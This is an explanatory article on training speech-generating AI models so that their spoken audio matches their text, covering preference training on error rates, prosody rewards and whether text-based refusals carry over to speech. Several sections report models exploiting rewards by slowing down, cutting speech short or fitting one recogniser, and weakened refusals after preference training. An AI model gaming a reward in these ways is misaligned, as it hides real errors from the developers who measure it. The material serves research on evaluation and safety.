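In most factual replies, the words convey nearly everything that matters. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gives the same information in a cheerful or a bored voice. Tone often repeats what the text conveys, and *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) cites earlier research suggesting that tone serves largely to direct the listener's attention. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, when a voice stopped sounding angry or sad, the wording often became less angry or sad too.

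Today's models also seem more likely to sound bland than sarcastic. Lin and colleagues found that most default to a happy or neutral tone, and Wang and colleagues describe much generated speech as flat. A flat voice rarely reverses the meaning of a statement, so the text is a reasonable guide to most spoken answers about facts if the spoken words match it.

The transcript is a weaker guide to refusals, warnings and replies to people in distress, where the listener also judges how serious or sincere the speaker is. "Those symptoms could mean a stroke" is correct in any tone, but a cheerful voice may make it sound less urgent. Better control of tone would help but also make misuse easier. Wang and colleagues warn that more expressive voices could be more persuasive and increase the risk of emotional manipulation, which a text filter could miss if the wording was harmless.

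## Training the model to say what it writes

Developers use two main steps to train a speech model to say its text aloud. The model first imitates recordings paired with their transcripts. It then generates its own speech, and further training favours the versions that match the text best. Most published measurements of the second step come from models reading single sentences aloud, which is easier than holding a conversation.

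### Errors in the training data

In the first step, the model learns to predict a recording's audio tokens from its text. The recordings need to cover many speakers and situations, and *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* states that a collection this broad inevitably contains wrong transcripts and mispronounced words. The Qwen team blames these errors for the Talker's hallucinations, in which its speech departs from the text.

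If a recording says "fifty" but its text says "fifteen", because of a speech recognition error or because a reader misread the script, training teaches the model to say "fifty" for "fifteen". More training on the same data does not help, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 2 percent of the recordings labelled "fifteen" contain "fifty", and nothing in the context distinguishes them, the model that fits the data best will say "fifty" for "fifteen" 2 percent of the time. Consistent errors do more damage. If a recogniser always misspells a certain name, the model learns to pair the sound of that name with the misspelling every time.

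If only one speaker in the collection uses a phrase, the Talker could learn to switch to that person's voice whenever the phrase appears. The Qwen team therefore trained the first Talker to keep voice and wording separate.

Developers can discard mismatched recordings, as Züfle and colleagues did for F-Actor, or train on a broad collection first and a cleaner one afterwards. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes training the Talker the second way, first on hundreds of millions of speech samples and then on high-quality data. The Qwen team credits the high-quality data with reducing the hallucinations learned from the noisy samples, but the report does not measure the effect of that data separately, so it is unclear how many hallucinations it removed. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for a speech synthesiser, which began with more than 5 million hours of recordings.

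### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Recordings of correct speech don't show a model which mistakes it tends to make. The preference stage does, because it uses the model's own output:

1. Choose a text and a voice.
2. Have the model speak the text several times, with random sampling so that the versions differ.
3. Transcribe each version with a speech recogniser.
4. Compare each transcript with the text and rank the versions by word error rate.
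5. Pair a version with few errors (the chosen one) with a version with many (the rejected one).
6. Use DPO to make the chosen version more likely relative to the rejected one.

Developers can build very large sets of pairs because nobody has to listen to the audio. The ranking for Qwen2.5-Omni also took account of wrong pauses at punctuation marks.

The DPO loss is

L = −E log σ( β [ log (P(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (P(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] )

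Here *x* is the input, which includes the text to be spoken. *y*⁺ is the chosen speech, and *y*⁻ is the rejected speech. P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under a copy frozen before this stage. The positive constant β sets how strongly changes from the frozen copy count. σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and E is the average over all pairs.

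As an example with invented numbers, take the six-digit code 100007. The chosen version includes every digit, and the rejected one drops a zero. The table gives the natural logarithm of each version's probability:

| Version | Frozen copy | Model after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, all digits spoken | −410 | −406 | +4 |
| Rejected, one zero missing | −405 | −411 | −6 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Afterwards, with β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31. The strength of the next adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so a pair has less influence as the model gets better at handling it.

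The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.31 if the chosen version had fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 13, even though the correct reading would also have become less likely. The loss covers every audio token in both versions, not just the missing zero, so the model needs many pairs to learn what the rejected versions have in common. *M5-TTS* (2026) describes a synthesiser with more specific feedback, which counts errors for each written character and can penalise the character that was spoken wrongly.

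Both spoken versions in a pair are attempts at the same text, and they are ranked without evaluating that text, so a clear reading of dangerous instructions would count as a success. This training can make the model more likely to say a refusal as written, but it can't make the model more likely to write one.

### How much the error rate falls

In *DeepTalk*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to an assistant, also known as DeepOmni, that generates text and audio in parallel from one network. They had noticed that its speech quality varied with the sampling settings. For the preference stage, they took 28,000 texts from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and had the model paraphrase them in text and speech. They then transcribed the speech with Whisper-large and ranked it by word error rate.

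The table shows error rates on Seed-TTS, a test in which models read given sentences aloud:

| Model | Chinese | English | Difficult sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTalk before DPO | 1.68% | 6.28% | 7.34% |
| DeepTalk after DPO | 1.41% | 3.25% | 7.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni before DPO | 1.70% | 2.72% | 7.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after DPO | 1.42% | 2.33% | 6.54% |
| Qwen3-Omni, final model | 1.07% | 1.39% | Not reported |

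DeepTalk's English error rate almost halved, but its score on difficult sentences hardly changed. Shao and colleagues suggest that DPO makes good versions more frequent but cannot help when the model never produces one. If a model speaks a text correctly with probability *q*, it produces at least one correct version in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With eight attempts, that probability is 83 percent when *q* is 0.2 but only 8 percent when *q* is 0.01. For the hardest texts, DPO would therefore mostly compare one wrong version with another. The choice of texts may also matter, since audiobooks contain few tongue twisters. However, Qwen2.5-Omni improved on the difficult sentences by 1.4 percentage points, so the method can help with them.

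The test can show little further improvement on ordinary English sentences. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* gives an error rate of 2.14 percent for human recordings and between 1.83 and 2.13 percent for the voices that the Qwen team fine-tuned after DPO. Qwen3-Omni's rate is lower still, but its report gives no figures from before DPO. Qwen3-Omni also had cleaner data and a different codec, so DPO's share of the improvement is unknown.

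The effect can also differ between languages. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that DPO reduced a synthesiser's error rate from 4.08 to 0.83 percent in German and from 5.01 to 3.22 percent in French. In Hindi, the error rate rose from 3.39 to 4.99 percent, even though an automatic measure of sound quality improved.

A model that speaks short sentences accurately may still make errors in conversation. Two studies, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Thebaud and colleagues, measured much higher error rates in dialogue for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had already had this training. Recogniser errors and formatting account for some of the difference, but dialogue also involves longer replies, more names and numbers, and a growing context. Kim and colleagues' self-distillation method addresses long conversations directly.

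### Helping the model keep its place

A model that loses its place in the text can skip or repeat words. *AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to DPO that rewards the model for moving through the text in order. The paper tests this on a text-to-speech model, which reads finished sentences aloud, not on an assistant that writes its own replies.

The term uses the model's attention. For each audio token, an attention head assigns weights to the positions in the text, and higher weights mean more influence on the result. In 3 of the model's 336 heads, the main weight moved steadily from the beginning of the text to the end. These heads seem to keep track of the reading position. If A(*t*, *j*) is the weight that a head gives to text position *j* at audio token *t*, and the text has *M* positions, the alignment term for that head is

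C = −(1/*M*) log Σ_π ∏ₜ A(*t*, π(*t*))

The sum covers every path π that visits all text positions in order, matching each to as many audio tokens as necessary. A "blank" option also lets an audio token match no position. This technique is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and a low value of C means that most of the weight is on such paths.

An invented example without blanks has two text positions and three audio tokens. The head gives the two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1 at the first token, 0.5 and 0.5 at the second, and 0.1 and 0.9 at the third. The weights along each of the two possible paths, 1–1–2 and 1–2–2, multiply to 0.405. These products sum to 0.81, so C = −½ log 0.81 = 0.11. If the head instead returns mostly to the first position at the third token, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, C rises to 1.20.

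The full loss is the DPO loss plus C multiplied by 0.1. Zhou and colleagues calculated C only for the chosen speech, so the model would not learn to follow the text through a faulty recording. To build their 156,000 pairs, they generated 20 to 30 versions of each item and kept a pair only if two speech recognisers agreed on it. They tested the result on 706 English sentences from Seed-TTS:

| Training | Word error rate | Sentences flagged for hallucinated content | Severe cases |
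|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 14.2% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 7.0% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| DPO with the alignment term | 5.2% | 11.3% | 0.6% |

Hallucinated content here means skipped, repeated or invented words, and a severe case has at least four such words, not counting function words such as "the". Ordinary DPO produced most of the improvement, and the alignment term reduced the flagged share further, from 15.0 to 11.3 percent. The true rates are probably lower, because people who checked clips blind found that about half the flags were false alarms. They also confirmed the order of the three versions, finding errors in 24, 10 and 5 clips out of about 53 for each version.

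More focused attention is not always better. When Zhou and colleagues applied the term to all the training recordings instead of adding it to DPO, attention became much more focused, but often on the wrong part of the text, and the detector still flagged 28.6 percent of sentences.

The method also helped much less with difficult material. On 500 long texts, including phone numbers, postcodes and tongue twisters, the share of severe cases fell only from 33.2 percent with ordinary DPO to 29.6 percent with the method. The term might be more or less useful for an assistant, because an assistant often starts speaking before the text is complete.

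### Errors that the reward misses

A reward based on WER has the same weaknesses as WER. In the earlier example about tablets, dropping "not" gave a lower WER than starting with "Um, so". If these were the only two versions, the recipe would train the model to prefer the one that reversed the advice.

Zhou and colleagues partly avoided this by never choosing a version with a missing word. But for texts of fewer than ten words they allowed one error of another kind, so "ten tablets" in place of "two tablets" could still pass in a short instruction. A natural next step would be to give negations, numbers and names more weight. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a similar keyword reward to train a speech recogniser.

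If the recogniser correctly transcribes a word that the voice slurred, the slurred version scores as well as a clear one, and training doesn't discourage it. *SwanVoice* (2026) uses a recogniser that transcribes individual speech sounds and tones instead of words. This was meant to correct the pronunciation of Chinese characters that can be read in several ways, since a word-based recogniser may write the right character even when the voice has mispronounced it. A sound-based recogniser might also detect a weak "t" in "can't", though it makes errors too.

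If the same recogniser provides both the reward and the test score, a model's score may improve because the model has learned to suit that recogniser. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by using different recognisers to build the pairs and to run the final test.

### When accurate speech becomes flat

Rewarding accuracy alone can make a voice monotonous. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, demonstrated this with a Korean synthesiser for call centres. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model speaks each text several times and a formula scores every version. If *R* is a version's score, its advantage is

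(*R* − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The score combined the character error rate with a measure of how probable the correct text was according to Whisper. Listeners then compared pairs of recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. The table converts their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

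| Training | Character error rate | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, accuracy and voice similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO on listeners' choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO on listeners' choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO on listeners' choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

With the accuracy reward, errors fell by about a quarter, but the pitch range narrowed and the Elo rating fell by 396 points. A drop of that size implies that listeners would prefer the original voice about nine times out of ten.

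Shin and colleagues tried to fix the problem by also rewarding similarity to the intended speaker's voice. The model then often kept talking after it had spoken the whole text, which raised the error rate above 40 percent. Some live assistants have done the same, though there is no evidence that a reward of this kind caused it.

DPO on listeners' choices worked better, even with only 200 pairs in each round. But Shin and colleagues applied it to the original model, so the experiment shows how to avoid flattening a voice, not how to repair one that is already flat. The model from the best round scored only 40 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 56 percent of comparisons. The 596 votes were spread over all the systems, so the two models may be equally good.

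This training does not always flatten speech. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a very similar reward and reports that speech became more accurate and more natural. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that listeners preferred their most accurate model to the one trained with ordinary DPO, by 46.0 to 33.6 percent, with the rest undecided. The comparison included only clips without hallucinations, so the preference did not simply reflect fewer wrong words. Results may differ partly because of the amount of training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a synthesiser trained with GRPO improved for the first 1,000 steps but deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500.

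Models can also exploit a reward by changing the length of their speech. Gao and colleagues note that synthesisers tend to slow down because slower speech is easier to recognise. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), the model sometimes cut its speech short instead. The researchers made this less common by adjusting the learning rate and introducing the strongest form of the reward gradually.

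### Rewarding more than the words

The usual remedy is to add rewards for other features of the voice. Gao and colleagues penalised versions whose length differed from the median of their group, and also rewarded variation in pitch and in the audio tokens. The table gives word error rates for their synthesiser:

| Reward | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 6.07% |
| Accuracy | 3.38% | 5.40% |
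| Accuracy and length | 3.33% | 5.28% |
| Accuracy, length and variety | 3.41% | 5.58% |

The length reward kept the speech from slowing down and slightly improved accuracy. Adding variety lost some of the gain in accuracy, so a developer choosing by WER alone would have picked the less expressive version. Gao and colleagues report that listeners liked the more varied version best.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines similar rewards in a weighted sum, with terms for content, length, variety, and natural rhythm and pauses, so a lively delivery can make up for a wrong word. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) limits this trade-off by setting the whole reward to zero if the character error rate exceeds a threshold. The model therefore gains nothing from what the paper calls "expressive gibberish". A single wrong digit in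 a long reply could still leave the error rate below the threshold.

Other rewards target specific features of delivery. *M5-TTS* checks whether each pause falls within an allowed range, with different limits for pauses inside a phrase and pauses at punctuation. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis, which matters in sentences like "I didn't say he stole it", where the meaning depends on which word is stressed. The developer still has to specify that word, and a text stream normally doesn't mark it.

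Human listeners can judge whether a delivery suits the words, and the Qwen team used human feedback to build the DPO pairs for Qwen3-TTS. But people who listen for naturalness may overlook wrong words. In Shin and colleagues' first round of DPO, listeners chose the more natural recording, and the character error rate doubled from 2.9 to 5.8 percent.

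## Whether alignment of the text carries over to speech

Rewarding accurate speech makes a model more likely to say a refusal as written, but the model must write the refusal first. Developers teach models to write refusals through alignment training, which trains a model to behave as they intend. Much of this training uses only text. To protect a listener, the model must still write the refusal when it is also generating audio, and the audio must convey it.

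Either step can fail without the other. If A is the percentage of questions or requests that a model handles correctly, the total loss is

A(text-only mode) − A(speech) = [A(text-only mode) − A(text stream)] + [A(text stream) − A(speech)]

In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) call the difference between text-only mode and the text stream the output-mode gap. They measured all three percentages, but mainly for maths questions, so applying their results to refusals is an inference.

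### Worse answers when the model speaks

Tan and colleagues tested two open models that interleave text and audio, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct. Each model answered the same spoken questions in text-only mode and in speaking mode. A program extracted the final answer from the text and scored it, then did the same with a Whisper transcript of the speech. The questions came from Spoken-MQA, a set of 1,402 spoken maths questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems in synthetic speech.

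| Model | Questions | Text-only mode | Text stream | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Spoken-MQA | 75.32% | 32.45% | 28.67% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | GSM8K | 69.22% | 39.50% | 36.16% |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct | Spoken-MQA | 66.26% | 53.85% | 50.14% |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct | GSM8K | 58.23% | 47.84% | 43.82% |

On Spoken-MQA, Step-Audio-2-mini got fewer than half as many answers right in its text when it also had to speak as when it only wrote. The accuracy of its text fell by 42.87 percentage points, and its speech was only another 3.78 points less accurate. A test that compared the text stream with the audio would therefore have missed most of the loss. Baichuan-Audio-Instruct's text lost less accuracy when it also had to speak, falling by 12.41 points on Spoken-MQA and 10.39 on GSM8K.

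The likely cause is the audio in the model's context. In text-only mode, each new text token depends on the question and the text so far. In speaking mode, it also depends on the audio tokens already produced, which usually outnumber the text tokens. If the model writes "that leaves 14" and needs the 14 two sentences later, a long run of audio tokens may separate the two. The underlying language model learned most of its arithmetic from text without such interruptions.

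The comparison does not prove that the audio tokens are the cause, because the two modes differ in other ways too. Recordings of conversation contain few long calculations, so a model may have learned to skip steps when it speaks. Step-Audio-2-mini also had a limit of 4,096 tokens for text and audio together, which left less room for text in speaking mode. For Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, the limit counted only text tokens. These different ways of counting could explain some of the difference between the two models, but Tan and colleagues do not report how many replies reached the limit.

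Asking for longer reasoning widened the gap. The team gave Step-Audio-2-mini 1,000 questions from VoiceBench's reasoning tasks, this time recorded by people. When told to answer briefly, the model was 56.8 percent accurate in text-only mode and 48.6 percent accurate in the text stream it produced while speaking. When told to reason step by step, it was 58.6 percent accurate in text-only mode and 39.6 percent accurate in the text stream.

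Refusals may carry over to speech better than maths does, because a refusal is more like a short answer than a calculation. An interleaved model can begin a refusal before any audio from that reply can interfere. GLM-4-Voice, for example, writes 13 text tokens before its first audio token, which is enough for "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". But short answers also lost 8.2 points in the reasoning test, and in a long conversation the context already contains audio from earlier replies. Some requests also become recognisably dangerous only when the model is partway through its answer.

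The problem may be smaller in a Thinker–Talker model, where the Thinker can generate its reply without the Talker's audio tokens in its context. Tan and colleagues did not test this kind of model.

### Using text-only mode as a teacher

Step-Audio-2-mini could clearly solve many of the problems it got wrong in speaking mode. Tan and colleagues therefore used its text-only mode to train its speaking mode, in a method called Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation (JO-OPD). Like the remedy that Kim and colleagues found for long conversations, it makes a model its own teacher:

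1. Play the model a spoken prompt and have it reply in speaking mode, with text and audio.
2. Choose a position in the text of that reply and remove all the audio tokens before it.
3. Give the remaining text and the original spoken prompt to a frozen copy of the model in text-only mode, and record its probabilities for the next text token. Keep only the 32 most likely tokens.
4. Train the model to predict the same probabilities when the audio tokens are still in its context.
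5. At positions where the next token is not text, train the model to stay close to the frozen copy in speaking mode, so that its speech does not deteriorate.

The loss is

L = CE(*q*, *p*) + L(preservation)

where *q* is the frozen copy's distribution over text tokens, *p* is that of the model in training, and CE is the cross-entropy between them. L(preservation) is the penalty from the fifth step.

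In an invented example, a customer pays for three £4 sandwiches with a £20 note. The model has written "The sandwiches cost £12, so the change is £", and the next token can only be 8 or 6. The frozen copy gives 8 a probability of 90 percent, but the model, with the audio in its context, gives 8 only 40 percent. The cross-entropy is −0.9 log 0.4 − 0.1 log 0.6, or 0.88. It would fall to its minimum, 0.33, if the model also gave 8 a probability of 90 percent.

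"On-policy" means that the model learns from its own replies. If it has written a wrong subtotal, it learns how text-only mode would continue from that subtotal, which it couldn't learn from someone else's error-free solution.

The team trained on 27,847 prompts and compared JO-OPD with ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own text-only answers. They also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. The table gives the accuracy of Step-Audio-2-mini in speaking mode:

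| Training | Spoken-MQA, text stream | Spoken-MQA, speech | GSM8K, text stream | GSM8K, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.45% | 28.67% | 39.50% | 36.16% |
| Fine-tuning on text-only answers | 31.60% | 28.32% | 42.76% | 39.80% |
| JO-OPD | 58.92% | 36.16% | 56.86% | 35.25% |
| JO-OPD without preservation | 59.99% | 29.74% | 58.38% | 30.02% |
| JO-OPD over the full vocabulary | 60.70% | 11.20% | 55.80% | 13.04% |

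JO-OPD reduced the output-mode gap on Spoken-MQA from 42.87 to 16.26 points, with almost no change in text-only accuracy. The text stream gained 26 points, but the speech gained only 7.5 points. On GSM8K, the text stream gained 17 points and the speech lost almost one. A developer who evaluated only the text would have overestimated how much the speech improved.

Much of the loss had moved from the writing to the speaking. The text and speech scores were within four points of each other on both tests before training, but more than 20 points apart afterwards. On Spoken-MQA, the model must have written a correct answer without saying it recognisably on at least 22.76 percent of the questions (58.92 − 36.16), which is at least 38.6 percent of those it answered correctly in writing. Some of these may be transcription errors, but the same recogniser transcribed the speech before training, when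 the difference was much smaller.

Tan and colleagues do not establish why the speech did not keep up with the text. The model may have begun to write longer or more technical solutions, which its audio component had been trained less to speak. The token limit may also have contributed. Text usually runs ahead of the speech, so a long reply could reach the limit after the model had written its final answer but before it had spoken it.

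The model in the last row of the table has the best text results on Spoken-MQA and by far the worst speech results. At least four fifths of its correct written answers had no correct spoken counterpart. It was trained to copy the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary, including audio tokens, whereas normal JO-OPD copies only the teacher's relative preferences among text tokens. A teacher in text-only mode gives audio tokens little probability, so the model probably learned to avoid them too.

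Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to what a developer might try first. Training on text-only answers raised text-only accuracy slightly but did not improve the text stream's accuracy on Spoken-MQA, so for this model, training in text-only mode did not carry over to speaking mode. This is weak evidence about refusals, because the model was trained on its own answers, not taught a new behaviour. Fine-tuning the model on its own speaking-mode replies lowered the text stream's accuracy to 23.61 percent, presumably because many of those replies were wrong.

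Learning only the teacher's most likely token, instead of the probabilities of 32 tokens, lowered the text stream's accuracy on Spoken-MQA from 58.92 to 40.94 percent. Accuracy rose with the number of prompts, from 36.95 percent after 2,000 to 49.71 percent after 8,000, so it might have continued to rise with a larger set.

The changes for Baichuan-Audio-Instruct were smaller but more balanced. On Spoken-MQA, JO-OPD raised the model's text score by 6.2 points and its speech score by 2.9. On GSM8K, text gained 1.1 points and speech gained 2.3. Improving the text therefore doesn't necessarily widen the gap between text and speech, but a developer has to measure both to know whether it has.

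### Why preference training often leaves out the audio

In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues offer a reason why lessons about text might not improve speech. They compared the gradients that the two kinds of token produce. A gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights against it. If *g*ₜ is the gradient from the text tokens and *g*ₛ the gradient from the speech tokens, a small training step of size η on the text changes the speech loss by about

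−η (*g*ₜ · *g*ₛ)

The dot product of the text and speech gradients is positive when they point in a similar direction, so learning about text also improves speech. Chen and colleagues measured the gradients' cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The average was close to zero, so the text and speech updates were nearly uncorrelated. The similarity also varied widely, so a particular step could help or harm speech.

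The near-zero similarity means only that training a model to write better answers does not, on average, make it better at reading them aloud. The model may still use its text when it speaks. If training changes a written answer from instructions to a refusal, the refusal becomes part of the context for the audio, and a model that reads its text reliably will speak the refusal.

Chen and colleagues also found that preference training is poorly suited to audio tokens. Each reply gets a single score, which is used to train hundreds of audio tokens, most of which had little effect on it. The resulting updates are small on average but noisy, and over many steps they can damage the voice.

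Their solution is to apply preferences to the text tokens alone and to use supervised training to keep the speech stable:

L = (1 − λ) L(supervised) + λ L(preferences, text tokens only)

The supervised loss is cross-entropy on both the text and the speech of example replies. The preference loss uses GRPO. The model generates four replies to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the audio of each from 1 to 5. Although the score comes from the speech, the preference loss adjusts only the probabilities of the text tokens. If the model writes a good refusal but garbles it in speech, the low score counts against the text, and only the supervised loss can teach the model to say it properly.

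The weight λ depends on how useful the scores are. Before smoothing, it is

λ = 0.8 × σ( *k* (*R*ₘₐₓ − 3) ) × Var(*R*) / 4

where *R* stands for the four scores, *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest of them, σ is the logistic function, and *k* sets how sharply the weight rises once the best reply scores above 3. The variance of scores between 1 and 5 is at most 4, so the last factor lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 1 and scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, λ is 0.8 × 0.88 × 0.31, or 0.22. If all four replies score the same, λ is zero and the model learns only from the examples. The team also averaged λ over successive steps, so that a single unusual group of replies would have little effect.

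The method was tested on VITA-Audio, an interleaved model, and Kimi-Audio, a parallel one. The table compares it with simpler methods on VITA-Audio. The text scores come from OpenAudioBench, which covers knowledge and reasoning, and from AdvBench. The speech scores come from VStyle, which uses a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | OpenAudioBench (text) | AdvBench refusals (text) | VStyle (speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
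| None | 55.0 | 94.1% | 2.55 |
| Supervised only | 50.7 | 99.2% | 2.59 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 65.0% | 1.22 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 71.3% | 2.56 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 96.3% | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 96.3% | 2.56 |
| Combined method | 57.6 | 97.1% | 2.91 |

DPO on all tokens ruined the speech. The average score on VStyle was 1.22, and a reply with the wrong content gets 1 point, so few replies were usable. DPO on the text tokens did not change the average speech score. Scores for empathy, which depends partly on wording, rose from 4.01 to 4.38, while scores for control of pitch, pace and similar features fell from 2.26 to 2.03.

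The combined method was best on both OpenAudioBench and VStyle. On Kimi-Audio, it raised the average score from 69.1 to 70.8 on OpenAudioBench and from 2.56 to 2.90 on VStyle. People who compared 80 pairs of replies preferred the trained VITA-Audio to the original, by 63.8 to 20.0 percent for helpfulness and 66.2 to 20.0 percent for naturalness.

Preference training for better conversation can weaken a model's refusals even in text. DPO on text tokens made VITA-Audio slightly better at several tasks, but its rate of written refusals to harmful requests on AdvBench fell from 94.1 to 71.3 percent. On Kimi-Audio, DPO on all tokens lowered the rate from 100 to 88.5 percent. The combined method avoided these drops, with refusal rates of 97.1 percent on VITA-Audio and 99.5 percent on Kimi-Audio.

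None of these benchmarks scored both the text and the speech of the same reply. The text answers improved and the speech became more expressive, but the results don't show how many of the better answers or written refusals a listener would have heard.

### Spoken refusals in Moshi

Moshi was trained to refuse requests in speech, so not all of its spoken refusals had to carry over from text. In the last stage of training, Défossez and colleagues included conversations in which a user makes unethical or sexually explicit requests and Moshi declines. They wrote the conversations with a language model and produced the audio with a synthesiser, so Moshi learned to write and speak each refusal at the same time.

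Défossez and colleagues tested the result only on the text that Moshi wrote. They explain that irony and tone also carry meaning, which makes speech hard to compare with text. On ALERT, a benchmark of requests about subjects such as weapons, drugs, hate and self-harm, Moshi had a safety score of 83.05. It ranked in the middle of a list of text models, above Mistral at 75.45 and below GPT-4 at 99.18.

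A later study of Moshi, *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025), graded the audio. The team collected conversations between Moshi and many volunteers, transcribed both sides, and discarded the users' recordings to protect their privacy. They then used a language model to look for bad replies, including unsafe ones, factual errors, interruptions and long silences, and to write better answers where necessary. Finally, they resynthesised the conversations and paired the bad replies with their replacements.

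The probability of a reply in Moshi splits into two factors:

P(text, audio | *x*) = P(text | *x*, audio) × P(audio | *x*, text)

Here *x* is the conversation so far, and both factors also depend on the user's audio during the reply. Wu and colleagues first used both factors in DPO, but training was unstable. They then kept only the first, so that training on preferences used the probability of the text tokens but not that of the audio tokens. They also divided by the length of each reply so that long replies would not dominate.

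The team took its results from a speech recogniser's transcripts of the audio, not from Moshi's text stream. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each transcript as a refusal or as compliance. The safety score averages ALERT and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that a model should answer:

| Preference training | Factual questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9% |
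| Text tokens only | 39.2% | 77.8% |
| Text and audio tokens, separate losses | 35.3% | 69.9% |
| Text and audio tokens, one loss | 35.5% | 69.7% |
| Text tokens, with supervised training on audio | 34.3% | 78.3% |

Preference training on the text tokens alone improved Moshi's speech, as transcribed by a speech recogniser. The safety score rose by 6.9 points, and by 11 points in a version of Moshi with a different voice. In one example, a user who wanted to steal something asked how to break into a house. The original Moshi offered tips, while the trained one said it could not help with anything illegal. This is the most direct evidence so far that a preference update restricted to text can affect spoken refusals.

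The rise in the safety score may not come entirely from better refusals. Wu and colleagues also trained versions of Moshi on only one kind of pair. Training on pairs that corrected the content of a reply lowered the safety score from 70.9 to 67.7 percent, while training on pairs that corrected a long silence raised it to 77.2 percent. After training on the silence pairs, Moshi also spoke an average of 88.5 words before it next paused, up from 20.8. Part of the improvement may therefore come from Moshi answering requests that it had previously met with silence or a few words. But the new answers in the silence pairs may have included refusals, and there were more than twice as many silence pairs as content pairs, so the comparison can't show whether talking more raised the score.

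Wu and colleagues did not score the text stream separately. A reply in which Moshi wrote a refusal but failed to say it would have lowered the safety score just as a reply with no written refusal would. Moshi scored 83.05 on its text in the earlier ALERT test, and the starting model in this study scored 80.0 on its speech. The two tests may have differed in their prompts, scoring and settings, so the three-point difference is not an estimate of the refusals lost in speech.

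The study also provides little evidence about delivery. Human raters judged longer conversations from transcripts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may neglect how Moshi sounded. The raters preferred the trained version on every measure in conversations of about 30 seconds, but results were more mixed in longer ones. Most of the training pairs concerned the first bad reply in a conversation, so Moshi was trained less on what came later.

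The two studies of text-only preferences agree that applying preferences to audio tokens does more harm than good, but they disagree about supervised training. Chen and colleagues found it essential for expressive speech, whereas in Moshi it lowered accuracy on factual questions from 39.2 to 34.3 percent. Differences in the data may explain the disagreement, because the preferred replies for Moshi were better in content and timing but not necessarily in sound. *WavAlign* also measured knowledge in the text, where damage to the audio would not appear. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* still includes the audio, combining rewards for meaning, sound quality and consistent emotion in one DPO objective.

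### How developers test for safety

Most published safety scores for speech models are based on their text and don't cover the audio. Kimi-Audio's AdvBench score of 100 percent, for example, means that it wrote a refusal every time. If the tester ran the model in text-only mode, the score also doesn't cover what the model writes while speaking. In the maths tests, speaking while writing made a difference of up to 43 points.

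Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, surveyed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech. Only 11 had a safety evaluation in a stated language, and another three addressed safety without naming the languages. For 13 models, the survey's table also records what kind of output the developers tested. It lists text alone for 12 of them, and both text and speech for Raon Speech, from the company behind Raon-SpeechChat.

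Some of the 12 models output only text, so testing their text was enough. Others, including Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, can speak. The table lists no output type for gpt-realtime-2 or Nova 2 Sonic, but it lists some form of safety training or safeguard for both. Their developers may have tested the audio without describing the tests in the surveyed documents.

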